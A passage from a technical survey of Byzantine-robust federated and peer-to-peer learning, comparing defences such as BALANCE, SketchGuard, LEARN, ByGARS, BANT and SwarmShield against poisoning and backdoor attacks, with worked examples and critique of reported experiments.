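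The artificial datasets are harder to trust. To build one, a peer needs to know how a neighbour trained, including its batch size and number of passes through the data, and the model it started from. Without a server, each peer starts the round from a different model, so only the neighbour can supply this information, and a malicious one can lie. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten neighbours, a peer compares 55 pairs of models and builds 11 datasets in every round, whereas with BALANCE it computes only ten distances.

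Sun and colleagues report that DFL-Dual also withstood an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, in which the attackers trained their models to do harm while staying close to the average honest model. However, the printed formula minimises the cosine similarity to that average, which would make a malicious model easier to detect, so it may be a misprint. The attackers also did not try to stay close to the target peer's own model, which is the one that matters most.

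### Screening before the download

A peer that uses any of these rules must download every neighbour's model before it can reject one. With 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters, the downloads total about 72 gigabytes per round. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with SketchGuard, an extra layer around BALANCE or a similar filter.

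SketchGuard compares short summaries of the models, called sketches. To make a sketch, a peer randomly assigns each parameter to one of a few hundred buckets, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and adds up each bucket. If all the peers use the same buckets and signs, the distance between two sketches is close to the distance between the models. For a network with about 834,000 parameters, a sketch of 400 numbers is about 0.05 per cent of the model's size.

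An attacker that knows which parameters are assigned to which buckets can change the model without changing its sketch. For example, if one bucket holds the first parameter minus the third, adding 100 to both leaves the sketch unchanged. SketchGuard therefore requires events to happen in a set order.

1. Each peer trains its model and sends its neighbours a cryptographic fingerprint, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
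2. Once the peers have exchanged fingerprints, they obtain a fresh random assignment for the round.
3. They exchange sketches, and each peer applies BALANCE's rule to them.
4. Each peer downloads the models that pass and applies BALANCE's rule again, this time to the full models.
5. It bans any neighbour whose model does not match its fingerprint or sketch.

Because of the second check, a misleading sketch can waste a download but cannot get a model accepted. In the experiments, SketchGuard's test error stayed within 0.003 of the original filter's. Under attack, peers transferred 70 per cent as much data as with BALANCE, and rounds on emulated slow and fast links took 61 per cent as long. Peers save data only by skipping downloads from rejected neighbours. SketchGuard assumes that most of each peer's neighbours are honest, so a peer that accepts all the honest ones can never skip more than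 half of the downloads.

Rangwala and colleagues also improve on the theory. Their result for the average of all the honest models allows non-IID data and does not treat cooperation between honest peers as an error. If two honest peers give each other equal weight, their pulls on each other cancel in the average, so only the accepted malicious models shift it. The result requires these symmetric weights, but SketchGuard by default gives equal weight to each accepted model, which is symmetric only if peers accept the same number of neighbours. It also requires that honest peers which accept each other form a connected network in every round, so it assumes that the filter never cuts off an honest peer with unusual data.

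### Distant honest models and close harmful ones

He and colleagues showed how filters can cut off honest peers even in a network with no attackers. They formed two groups of ten peers with a single link between the groups. One group had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9, so each could learn the other five digits only through that link. With the trimmed mean, UBAR and a rule based on the geometric median, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, because the peer at each end of the link had nine neighbours with data like its own and discarded the one whose data differed. Clipping did about as well as plain averaging, because a distant neighbour can still move a peer's model by up to the clipping radius.

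BALANCE does not compare neighbours with each other, so the nine could not outvote the one. But if the two groups ever drifted further apart than the limit, nothing would pull them back together, and the limit would keep shrinking. Rejection can also be one-sided. Suppose the models of two honest peers have lengths of 10 and 8 and are 2.7 apart. At the start of training, the first peer's limit is 3.0 and the second's is 2.4, so the first accepts the second's model but the second rejects the first's.

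The experiments by Fang and colleagues may have been an easy test of this part of the rule. The peers started from a common model, exchanged models in every round and used a small learning rate (0.0003 for MNIST), all of which keep honest models close together. Models would drift further apart if peers trained longer between exchanges to save bandwidth.

A neighbour's model can be close to the peer's own and still do harm. A network that recognises digits usually computes a score for each digit, which includes a constant adjusted in training. Raising one score by 3 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 20. If a peer's model has a length of 10 and a malicious neighbour returns a copy with 3 added to the constant for the digit 1, the copy is at a distance of 3, so BALANCE accepts it in the first round. If two of ten neighbours do this and the other eight agree with the peer, the peer's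 constant rises by 0.3. If every honest peer has two such neighbours, all their models shift together, so averaging with each other doesn't correct the shift. Only their training works against it, and has to do so in every round.

Clipping has the same weakness. With a radius of 1 and equal weights, the two neighbours could raise the constant by 0.18 per round. They would need to see the peer's model before replying. Fang and colleagues allow this in their threat model but did not test the attack, so it is unclear whether training could offset the increase.

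Their backdoor test was also easy for a distance-based rule to pass. They used the scaling attack with a factor equal to the number of peers, usually 20, which puts the hostile models far outside BALANCE's limit. A patient attacker could leave out the scaling and send a model that is accurate, close to everyone else's and still carries the backdoor. SketchGuard would not stop it either, because a model inside the limit passes both of its checks.

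## Discarding extremes through repeated exchange

In BALANCE and clipping, a peer judges its neighbours by its own model, so a harmful model can pass if it is close enough to the peer's own. LEARN, the method of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, instead relies on knowing that at most f of the n peers in the network are Byzantine. Whenever a peer combines vectors, it uses this limit to decide how many extreme ones to discard. The peers exchange and combine their results repeatedly until they nearly agree. The method learns no trust weights and keeps no record of which peers behaved well.

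Peers don't need to know who the attackers are, but they need a correct limit, f, on how many there are. Suppose ten peers set f to 3, and each drops the three largest and three smallest values it receives for a parameter. If four peers are malicious and all send 1,000,000, one of these values survives. Averaging it with the other three remaining values gives about 250,000.

### Averaging agreement

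Without a server to send everyone the same model, a malicious peer can send each honest peer something different, so honest peers can get different results even when they follow the same rule.

Suppose four honest peers hold the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth peer is malicious. Each honest peer drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other three. If the attacker sends −9 to one honest peer, that peer averages 0, 1 and 2 and gets 1. If the attacker sends 9 to another, that peer averages 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2. Their results differ by 1 even though both peers dropped the attacker's value.

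Repeating the exchange reduces the disagreement. The honest values spanned a range of 3 at the start and at most 1 after one exchange. The attacker can repeat the trick, but each exchange still cuts the range to at most a third of what it was.

Agreement alone is not enough, since the peers could all agree on a useless value. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define a problem called averaging agreement, which has two requirements. Let x be the honest peers' starting vectors, y their final ones, and Δ the largest distance between any two honest vectors. For any chosen precision N,

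Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x) / 2^N

‖average of y − average of x‖ ≤ C · Δ(x)

The first requirement brings the honest peers close together. The second keeps them near their true average, and a smaller constant C means a more accurate result. In the example, an attacker that sends −9 to everyone moves the honest average from 1.5 to 1. The range was 3, and a shift of 0.5 is one sixth of that, so C must be at least one sixth.

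Older forms of agreement are stricter than averaging agreement. Exact agreement is resource-intensive, and no deterministic method can guarantee it when messages may take arbitrarily long. Another form lets the peers' results differ slightly but requires each result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest region without dents that contains them all (for three points, a triangle). Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that the standard method for meeting this requirement needs more than d + 1 peers for each attacker, where d is the number of parameters. A model with 100,000 parameters would need over 100,000 peers to tolerate a single attacker. Averaging agreement avoids needing so many peers by letting results fall outside the convex hull.

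El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume a strong attacker that controls all the Byzantine peers, knows everything in the system, and can delay honest messages for any finite time. It cannot forge honest peers' messages or invent extra identities. They also assume that every peer has a link to every other. Because Byzantine peers may stay silent, a peer waits for at most n − f messages, and some of these may come from Byzantine peers while honest messages are still on their way.

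### One round of training

All honest peers generate the same starting model from a shared random seed. In round t, each of them takes four steps.

1. It computes a gradient on a random batch of its own examples.
2. It runs averaging agreement on the gradients with N = ⌈log₂ t⌉ (log₂ t, rounded up). This reduces the largest difference between honest peers' gradients by a factor of at least t.
3. It takes a training step with the agreed gradient.
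4. It runs averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, which at least halves the largest difference between them.

Step 4 is needed because the agreed gradients still differ slightly. If these differences shrank only in proportion to 1/t and nothing brought the models back together, the differences could add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

However, step 4 also lets the attacker shift the average model by up to C times the largest difference between honest models. Training can converge only if these differences shrink, so the peers agree on the gradients more and more precisely as training continues.

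The batch size also grows by one example per round, up to a ceiling. Early in training, the true gradient is large, so a noisy estimate is good enough. Near the end, the gradient is small, and an attacker's manipulation could go undetected among the noise.

If the data are IID, the peers can skip step 2 and exchange only their models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the peers can then make the average gradient as small as they choose.

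### Why learning is as hard as averaging

The central theorem turns any solution to averaging agreement into a method for training. With non-IID data and enough rounds, the peers' models end up close together, and the gradient of the average honest loss at their average model satisfies

length of the gradient ≤ (1 + δ) · C · K

The length is a root mean square over the randomness in training. K is the largest difference between two honest peers' true gradients at the same parameters, so it measures how much their data differ. The peers can make δ as small as they like by training for longer. C is the constant from averaging agreement, so better averaging gives a better guarantee for learning.

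Conversely, a method that can train a model despite attackers can also solve averaging agreement. To average their vectors x_j, the peers each set their loss to half the squared distance between the model θ and their own vector. Each gradient is then θ − x_j, and the average loss is lowest exactly at the average of the vectors. The largest difference between two peers' gradients equals the largest distance between their vectors. A training method with constant C therefore solves averaging agreement with almost the same constant.

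This equivalence lets El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove limits on learning by studying averaging, which is a simpler problem. If no method can average the peers' vectors well, no method can train well on data that differ between peers.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

One of their two solutions is minimum-diameter averaging. A peer that has received q vectors finds the group of q − f vectors with the smallest distance between its two most distant members. It averages this group and sends the result in the next exchange. If it received 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 with f = 1, it would drop 50 and send 1.05.

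A malicious vector that survives cannot be far from the honest ones. At least q − f of the received vectors are honest, so the peer could always choose a group no wider than the spread of the honest vectors. The group it chooses is at least as compact and contains some honest vectors, so any malicious vector in it is no further from those than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other.

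The method requires n ≥ 6f + 1. With six peers and one attacker, the attacker can almost completely prevent agreement. Suppose the honest peers hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker sends −1.9 to the two peers at −1 and delays one of the messages from the peers at 1. The two peers at −1 receive −1.9, −1, −1, 0 and 1. The four values from −1.9 to 0 span 1.9, while the four from −1 to 1 span 2, so the peers drop the honest 1 and average the rest to get −0.975. The attacker does the reverse to the peers at 1, which get 0.975. The disagreement falls only from 2 to 1.95. If the attacker sent values closer to −2 and 2, it would fall even less.

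The search for the most compact group is also slow. With 55 peers and f = 9, a peer that waits for 46 vectors must compare about 1.1 billion groups. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a peer that trusts its own data instead drop the f vectors furthest from its own and average the rest. This takes time proportional to the number of vectors but requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) built the method MoNNA on this idea in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*. It adds momentum and needs only one exchange per round when n ≥ 11f. As in BALANCE, each peer compares the models it receives with its own, but the limit f, rather than a distance, determines how many it drops.

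### Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean

The other solution tolerates more attackers, with n ≥ 3f + 1. It combines the trimmed mean with two techniques from distributed computing. The first, reliable broadcast, stops a sender from giving different vectors to different peers. The peers tell each other what they received and accept a vector only when enough of them report the same one. The second, a witness mechanism, ensures that any two honest peers have at least n − f vectors in common. Each peer then takes the trimmed mean, dropping f values from each end. The peers repeat these steps until their vectors are close enough to each other.

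After trimming, every remaining value lies between the lowest and highest honest values, because at most f values can lie beyond either end. Two honest peers also keep many of the same values, so their averages move closer together. Each exchange shrinks the range of honest values for each parameter to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size, which is one third in the example with five peers.

The protection applies to each parameter separately. The result lies within the smallest box that contains all the honest vectors, with its sides parallel to the axes, which *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* calls "box validity" in its 2025 account of such guarantees. With many parameters, the corners of this box can be much further from the honest vectors than these are from each other. The constant is therefore fairly large:

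C = 4f/√h

where h = n − f is the number of honest peers.

### The limit of one third

No method can solve averaging agreement if n ≤ 3f and messages can take arbitrarily long. An example with nine peers, three of them controlled by an attacker, shows why. Three of the honest peers hold 0 and the other three hold 1. The attacker delays all messages between these two groups, and its own peers send 0 to the first group and 1 to the second.

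A peer in the first group receives 0 from six peers, counting itself, and nothing from the other three. Those three might be the attackers, in which case every honest peer holds 0 and the only correct result is 0. The peer can't wait for more messages, because attackers might never send any, so it has to settle on 0. By the same reasoning, a peer in the second group has to settle on 1. More exchanges don't help, because the attacker can repeat the delays.

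Adding an honest tenth peer lets each peer wait for seven messages. If the honest peers are split into two groups, one group now has at most three members. That group and the three attackers can supply only six messages, so each of its members must hear from at least one honest peer outside the group.

The requirements are easier to meet in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time and a peer can treat silence as a fault. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that minimum-diameter averaging then needs n ≥ 4f + 1 and the trimmed mean n ≥ 2f + 1. They give a brief calculation for the first bound but no proof for the second. Under these bounds, with ten peers, minimum-diameter averaging tolerates two attackers instead of one, and the trimmed mean tolerates four instead of three. The synchronous method that Cambus and colleagues proposed in 2025 also trims each parameter separately,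 but it still requires fewer than a third of the peers to be Byzantine.

### The cost for ten peers

The trimmed-mean method reaches precision N after at most

⌈((N + 1) · ln 2 + ln √h) / s⌉ iterations, where s = (n − 3f)/(n − 2f)

With ten peers and f = 3, seven peers are honest and s is 1/4. In round 1,000, the peers agree on their gradients with N = 10, so the formula gives (7.62 + 0.97)/0.25 = 34.4, which rounds up to 35 iterations. Agreeing on the models, with N = 1, takes another ten iterations.

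In each of these 45 iterations, every peer sends a full-sized vector to the others by reliable broadcast. With a million parameters of four bytes each, a peer would send at least 1.6 gigabytes to the other nine in that round, not counting the extra messages that make the broadcast reliable. In a single plain exchange, it would send 36 megabytes. On a connection of 10 megabits per second, the 45 iterations would take at least 22 minutes or so, and the plain exchange about half a minute.

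The formula gives slightly more iterations than needed. The range shrinks to at most three quarters of its previous size in each iteration, so 30 iterations would be enough for the gradients and nine for the models. The assumed number of attackers, f, affects the count much more. With f = 1, the formula gives only ten iterations for the gradients and three for the models. Peers that assume a larger f must run the extra iterations even if no attackers are present.

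The version of LEARN that Fang and colleagues tested in 2024 needed less communication than this. They describe peers exchanging updates ⌈log₂ t⌉ times, which is ten times in round 1,000, and do not mention reliable broadcast. They appear to have used the precision N as the number of exchanges. With ten peers and f = 3, ten exchanges would guarantee only an 18-fold reduction in each parameter's range, not the thousandfold reduction in disagreement that the proof requires. Each peer was also linked to only some of the others, which the theory does not allow.

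### A guarantee that training alone can beat

For n = 10 and f = 3, C is 12/√7, or about 4.5, so LEARN guarantees that the average gradient is at most about 4.5 times K, the largest difference between honest peers' gradients.

A peer can get a better guarantee than LEARN's by training alone. If it trains until the gradient of its own loss is zero, the other honest peers' gradients at that point differ from its own by at most K, so each has a length of at most K. The average gradient over all seven honest peers, including the peer's own zero, then has a length of at most 6/7 of K, or 0.86K, which is less than a fifth of LEARN's bound. However, LEARN also guarantees that the honest peers end up with similar models, and training alone does not.

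The table compares the constants for several networks, assuming that each peer waits for n − f messages. The last column gives 2f/h, the limit that El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved for every method without synchrony.

| Peers | Assumed attackers | Trimmed mean | Minimum diameter | Training alone | Best possible for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1.63 | 2.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
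| 10 | 3 | 4.54 | not possible | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.22 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

With three attackers among ten peers, the best possible constant is the same as for training alone, as it is whenever n = 3f + 1. At this limit of what LEARN tolerates, no method could guarantee a smaller gradient, in terms of K, than a peer can reach by itself.

The guarantees become useful when attackers are rare. With three malicious peers, minimum-diameter averaging is guaranteed to beat training alone if there are at least 27 peers, but the trimmed mean needs 149. These are worst-case bounds, so cooperation may well do better in practice, although the theory does not show this.

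A server can give a stronger guarantee. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for a server that works whenever most clients are honest. The rule's result is always less than √2 radii from the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the honest vectors. By a standard geometric bound on that radius, the result's distance from the honest average is at most about 1.7 times that of the farthest honest vector. The corresponding figure for the trimmed mean is 4.5 with three attackers among ten peers. Part of the difference comes from the server receiving every vector and making one decision for everyone.

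All these bounds are multiples of how much the honest peers differ. LEARN's measure of this, K, can be infinite because it is the largest difference over all possible parameters, including those the peers never reach in training. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and two honest peers have losses θ²/2 and 2θ². Their gradients are θ and 4θ, which differ by 3θ, and this grows without limit as θ does. K is therefore infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound, even though both losses are minimised at θ = 0.

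*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks. Robust training worked in its experiment, but theories that put a fixed limit on the difference between gradients could not explain why. The paper proposes a limit that grows with the size of the average gradient, which covers such cases.

### Speed tests and tests with attackers

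El-Mhamdi and colleagues' 2021 experiments measured speed and convergence with no attackers present, and set f to 1 throughout. On seven machines training a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, both solutions converged much like plain averaging.

On ten machines, they measured how many updates the system made per second, using models with up to 23 million parameters. Minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 on IID data, and almost triple on non-IID data. The trimmed mean with reliable broadcast slowed it more than tenfold, and its slowdown on non-IID data was twice that on IID data. The slowdown was greatest for small models, because plain averaging of small models leaves much of the network's capacity free, while the repeated exchanges congest it.

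These machines were in one cluster, with two 10-gigabit connections each. Volunteers on home connections would probably see much larger slowdowns. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also say they had not optimised the code, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Farhadkhani and colleagues, three of whom had worked on LEARN, pointed out that it had not been tested under attack. When they ran attacks, its accuracy was poor. They also found that each peer computed 2,001,000 gradients in 2,000 rounds, 20 times as many as with the other methods, because LEARN's batch grows by one example per round. In theory, halving the permitted error takes about 32 times as many gradients with LEARN but only four times as many with MoNNA, so the gap widens as the target becomes stricter.

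In 2025, Cambus and colleagues tested minimum-diameter averaging on handwritten digits with ten participants, one of which reversed the sign of its gradients. The data were only slightly non-IID, with most participants holding a tenth of each digit's examples. The rule reached over 91 per cent accuracy with a server, but training did not converge without one, and after 100 rounds only some of the honest peers had good models.

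This was only a partial test of LEARN. As Cambus and colleagues describe it, the peers agree on gradients but never exchange models, which is the step LEARN uses to pull the models back together. One would expect the models to drift apart without that step, and the result suggests that it is essential.

The same experiment tested a variant that replaces the average of the most compact group with its geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the group's members. Cambus and colleagues prove that attackers can keep honest peers apart for ever under this variant. Yet the variant reached 77.8 per cent accuracy in the test where ordinary minimum-diameter averaging failed. The attacker in that test only reversed its gradients, so the variant might do much worse against the attack used in the proof.

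### Minorities

El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that their method, like others of its kind, essentially filters out outliers and may discard "minorities with vastly diverging views". They leave the trade-off between robustness and inclusiveness to future research.

This can happen without an attack, as with the peers that held only three digits each. Suppose seven honest peers have each learned something different, so each one's gradient has a 1 for its own parameter and a 0 for the other six. Three more peers send only zeros. The average of the honest gradients is 1/7 for every parameter. With f = 3, each peer drops the three largest values for each parameter, including the only 1. The result is zero for every parameter, so the model learns nothing from any peer.

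In this case every peer holds the same vector of zeros, which is only 0.38 from the honest average, while the guarantee allows a distance of 6.4. More exchanges would not change the result, because the peers already agree.

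## Trust weights built up from past behaviour

LEARN keeps no record of who sent harmful vectors, and FLTrust calculates its trust scores afresh in every round. Other methods give each participant a weight that carries over from round to round, usually by a rule of this form:

new weight = (1 − β) · old weight + β · evidence

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the current round counts. A record of past rounds is useful because a single round is noisy, and an honest update based on a small batch may raise the loss by chance. If the evidence in different rounds is independent, the weight settles around the average of the evidence, with a standard deviation √(β/(2 − β)) times that of the evidence from a single round. When β is 0.1, this factor is 0.23.

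Averaging past evidence removes noise but not bias, so the weights favour honest participants only if the evidence favours them on average. If the evidence favours attackers, averaging over a longer history makes the mistake more stable. How well these methods work therefore depends mainly on where their evidence comes from.

### Scores that can turn negative

Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, take the evidence from a small clean dataset on a server, much like FLTrust's root dataset. The faster of their two methods, ByGARS++, gives each client i a reputation score q_i, which starts at zero. In each round, the server updates the model x and then the scores:

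x ← x − η Σ q_i · g_i

q_i ← (1 − β) · q_i + β · ⟨g_i, v⟩

Here g_i is the client's gradient, v is the server's gradient on its clean examples, η is the learning rate, and ⟨g_i, v⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients.

Scores can be negative, which lets the server use what some attackers send. If v is (1, 0) and a client always sends (−1, 0), its score approaches −1. Multiplying the client's vector by a score of −1 gives (1, 0), the same contribution as an honest client's. Unlike FLTrust, which did badly with negative scores, ByGARS++ does not divide by the sum of the scores.

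Regatti and colleagues tested both methods with eight clients, IID data and 250 clean examples. On CIFAR-10, the model learned about as well when all eight clients reversed their gradients as when none did. Both methods also worked when seven of the eight clients used a mixture of attacks.

The "A little is enough" attack was harder to withstand. With four attackers among the eight clients, ByGARS++ failed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the slower ByGARS lost some accuracy but kept working. ByGARS tries a step with the current scores, measures the gradient of the clean loss at the resulting point, and adjusts the scores to lower that loss. It repeats this several times before each model update, so its scores take the current gradients into account, whereas ByGARS++ uses scores from earlier rounds.

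ByGARS++ provably converges for strongly convex losses. The proof assumes that each attacker multiplies an honest gradient by a random number whose distribution never changes. The average multiplier must also be nonzero for at least one client.

The theorem describes a slower method than the one used in the experiments. In theory, each score tends towards a multiple of the squared length of the true gradient, so the model's step is proportional to the cube of that length, and halving the length shrinks the step to an eighth. In the experiments, the server avoided this slowdown by rescaling all gradients to fixed lengths, a change the proof does not cover.

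The assumption that a client's behaviour stays the same matters more. Suppose an attacker reverses its gradients until its score is −1, then sends honest ones. The server multiplies these by the negative score and moves the model the wrong way. With β at 0.1 and evidence of 1 per round, the score stays negative, and the harm continues, for seven rounds.

The delay can be longer late in training, because Regatti and colleagues reduce β as training continues. Near the minimum, honest gradients point in almost random directions, and continuing to adjust scores in response would make them unreliable. But when scores hardly change, a client that turns hostile late also keeps most of the trust it built up earlier.

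### Testing each update as well as its sender

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine a running weight with a fresh test of every update. Their method, BANT, measures how far each client's gradient lowers the loss f on the server's trial data:

s_i = max(0, f(x) − f(x − η · g_i))

ω_i ← (1 − β) · ω_i + β · s_i / Σ s_j

x ← x − η Σ ω_i · g_i, counting only clients with s_i > 0

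If no gradient lowers the trial loss, the server uses 1/n as the evidence for each of the n clients and leaves the model unchanged for that round.

Memory keeps an honest client from losing its weight after one unlucky batch, but Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also lets an attacker keep its weight while attacking. The condition in the last line guards against this by excluding a client from any round in which its gradient raises the trial loss, even if the client has earned half of the total weight.

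But such a client can slow training, because the server doesn't redistribute the weight of the clients it leaves out. If those clients hold 60 per cent of the total, the remaining weights add up to only 0.4. A client can also lower the trial loss while planting a backdoor, and its earned weight then makes the backdoor stronger.

BANT needs only one honest client in each round, and the server does not have to know how many there are. For convex losses, Molodtsov and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

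(4n / (βG)) · D/(ηT) + 6Lησ² + 3δ + 4ζ

where G is the number of honest clients, D is the distance of the starting trial loss from its minimum, L is the greatest curvature, and σ² is the noise in the gradients. The last two terms do not shrink with more training. δ reflects how much honest clients' data differ, and ζ reflects the limited size of the trial dataset. The theorem also requires the honest clients' gradients to be fairly similar, so it does not cover arbitrary non-IID data.

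The factor n/(βG) shows how much remembering past behaviour weakens the guarantee. It is 50 with ten clients, two of them honest, and β at 0.1. AutoBANT, a variant without memory, doesn't have this factor. In each round, it looks for the weights that would lower the trial loss most, and its guarantee also covers non-convex losses. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the version with memory.

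Molodtsov and colleagues trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on heart recordings from five hospitals. The server used 100 recordings from a separate public dataset as its trial data. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases found and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | BANT | AutoBANT |
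|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Label flipping, 60% malicious | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Random gradients, malicious majority | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reversed average of honest gradients, 80% malicious | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| "A little is enough", 40% malicious | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

At 80 per cent, only one of the five hospitals was honest. BANT still did well, although it lost some accuracy. A round took about 12 per cent longer than with plain averaging.

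Molodtsov and colleagues point out that AutoBANT's search for the best weights leaves attackers with small positive ones. This may explain its weaker results more simply than its lack of memory does. FLTrust does not require an honest majority, although Molodtsov and colleagues attribute its failures to relying on one. It also failed under the last attack with only two malicious hospitals. If it used the same 100 recordings as its root dataset, the direction of its reference update may have been too noisy. None of the attacks involved a client that changed its behaviour during training.

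### Reputation between peers

Peers training without a server usually have no clean dataset to supply the evidence. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) uses agreement among the neighbours instead. Each peer takes the median of its neighbours' models, parameter by parameter, and measures the distance d between each neighbour's model and that median. The evidence is exp(−d/s), where s is the standard deviation of these distances. Every neighbour starts with a reputation of 1, and β is 0.3. The peer averages the models, weighting each in proportion to the neighbour's reputation.

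This evidence has a flaw that a longer memory cannot fix. Suppose three honest neighbours are 1 away from the median and a hostile one is 101 away. The standard deviation is about 43, so the hostile neighbour scores exp(−101/43), or about 0.10. If it moves ten times further away, the standard deviation also grows about tenfold and the score hardly changes. Its share of the average settles at about 2.4 per cent, but its vector can be any length. It can therefore move the average as far as it wants, as it could with plain averaging, unless the peer also limits the length of the vectors or rejects neighbours with low reputations.

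Attackers that send similar models can also shift the median. Bouhaddi and Adi therefore add an alarm that goes off when the neighbours' distances vary very little, most neighbours have a high reputation, and the peer's loss on its own data stays high. The peer then gives its own model 95 per cent of the weight for ten rounds.

The simulation had 50 peers, with an average of four neighbours, learning from non-IID MNIST data. Reputation alone detected more than 65 per cent of attackers when a peer had one hostile neighbour, but only 42 per cent when 40 per cent of the neighbours colluded and 18 per cent when all of them did. Adding the alarm kept detection above 90 per cent in every case. These figures are incomplete without the rate at which the method mistook honest neighbours for attackers, because a peer that suspected everyone would detect every attacker. The alarm also relies on a high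 loss, so an accurate model with a backdoor would not trigger it.

Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmShield*, have the peers elect a leader in each round. The leader groups similar models, finds the centre of the main group, and updates each peer's trust T:

T ← (1 − β) · T + β · (1 − d / d_max) − penalty

Here d is the peer's distance from the centre and d_max is the largest such distance. The penalty applies if a peer's model does not match the cryptographic fingerprint it published earlier. The leader leaves out peers whose trust is too far below the average, but they can return after a waiting period if they behave better.

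In every round, at least one peer is furthest from the centre and so receives evidence of zero, even if all the peers are honest. If the same honest peer is furthest each time because its data are unusual, its trust falls towards zero.

The leader is another risk because it combines the models and publishes the result, which the others adopt. The fingerprints do not show whether the leader combined the models correctly. Peers vote for a leader based on past trust, so a patient attacker could build up trust, become leader and then replace the combined model.

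The main results are hard to interpret. Justine and colleagues report that, when one of three peers was malicious, SwarmShield raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks from about 58 to 71 per cent. But when there was no attack, accuracy was 58.6 per cent without the defence and 58.0 per cent with it. The attacks had done almost no harm, so blocking them cannot explain the 13-point gain, which must come from some other difference between the runs.

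A separate test with ten clients, three of them malicious, gives a better idea of what the trust weights contribute. Removing the weights reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points under one attack and by less than half a point under two others. These runs based trust on how common a client's update was among those in the main group, not on the formula above.

The grouping fails when attackers are numerous enough to form the main group. Under a label-flipping attack, accuracy was 81.6 per cent when 30 per cent of participants were malicious and 2.4 per cent when half were. Random guessing would have scored at least 10 per cent on any of the datasets tested, so the model had probably learned the false labels.

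### Evidence from outside the training

In *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* (2022), Yemini, Nedić, Gil and Goldsmith studied a different kind of evidence for networks of physical devices such as robots. Each device receives a trust observation between 0 and 1 with every message, derived, for example, from the physical properties of the radio signal. Values above 0.5 suggest an honest sender and values below 0.5 a malicious one, though any single observation may be wrong.

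The theory requires the observations to average more than 0.5 for honest senders and less than 0.5 for malicious ones. Over many rounds, a small difference from 0.5 is enough to tell them apart. Suppose an honest neighbour's observations average 0.6, and a device keeps a running total of (observation − 0.5). If the observations are independent, a standard bound shows that the chance of a negative total after t rounds is at most exp(−0.02t). This limit is 14 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 0.005 per cent after 500.

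The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) states that, as a result, the honest devices reach the best solution for their own combined data with probability 1, even if more than half of the network's connectivity is malicious. Krum and the median cannot guarantee this.

The guarantee depends on evidence that an attacker cannot easily improve by sending better values. Peers that train over the internet have no radio signals to compare. If they use loss or distance from the median instead, an attacker can behave well for a while and earn observations above 0.5, which breaks the assumption. A running total that never discounts old observations makes this worse because 500 rounds of good behaviour could take 500 rounds of equally strong bad evidence to cancel.

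### Validators in open training runs

Language models offer another source of evidence, because the training text is usually available to everyone. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that scores participants and pays them in cryptocurrency. Anyone can join without approval. A participant called a validator does the scoring in each round:

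1. It picks a few participants at random and measures how far a small step along each one's update lowers the loss on a random sample of text.
2. It ranks them by the result and adjusts their running ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
3. It repeats the loss test on text that it had assigned to each participant for that round. A running average, μ, rises if the update helps more on the assigned text than on the random text, and falls otherwise.
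4. It makes cheap checks on a larger group, such as whether the update arrived on time and whether the participant's copy of the model is current. A failure multiplies μ by 0.75.
5. It multiplies each participant's rating by μ. The participants with the highest scores enter the average with equal weight, and the rest have no influence.

The ratings use ranks because the loss reduction varies greatly from round to round, even when a participant does nothing differently. The assigned text discourages copying because a copied update should help no more on the copier's assigned text than on random text, so μ should stay near zero.

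Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The validator tested five participants per round, and the system averaged the updates of the top 15. On three benchmarks, the model performed about as well as one trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps.

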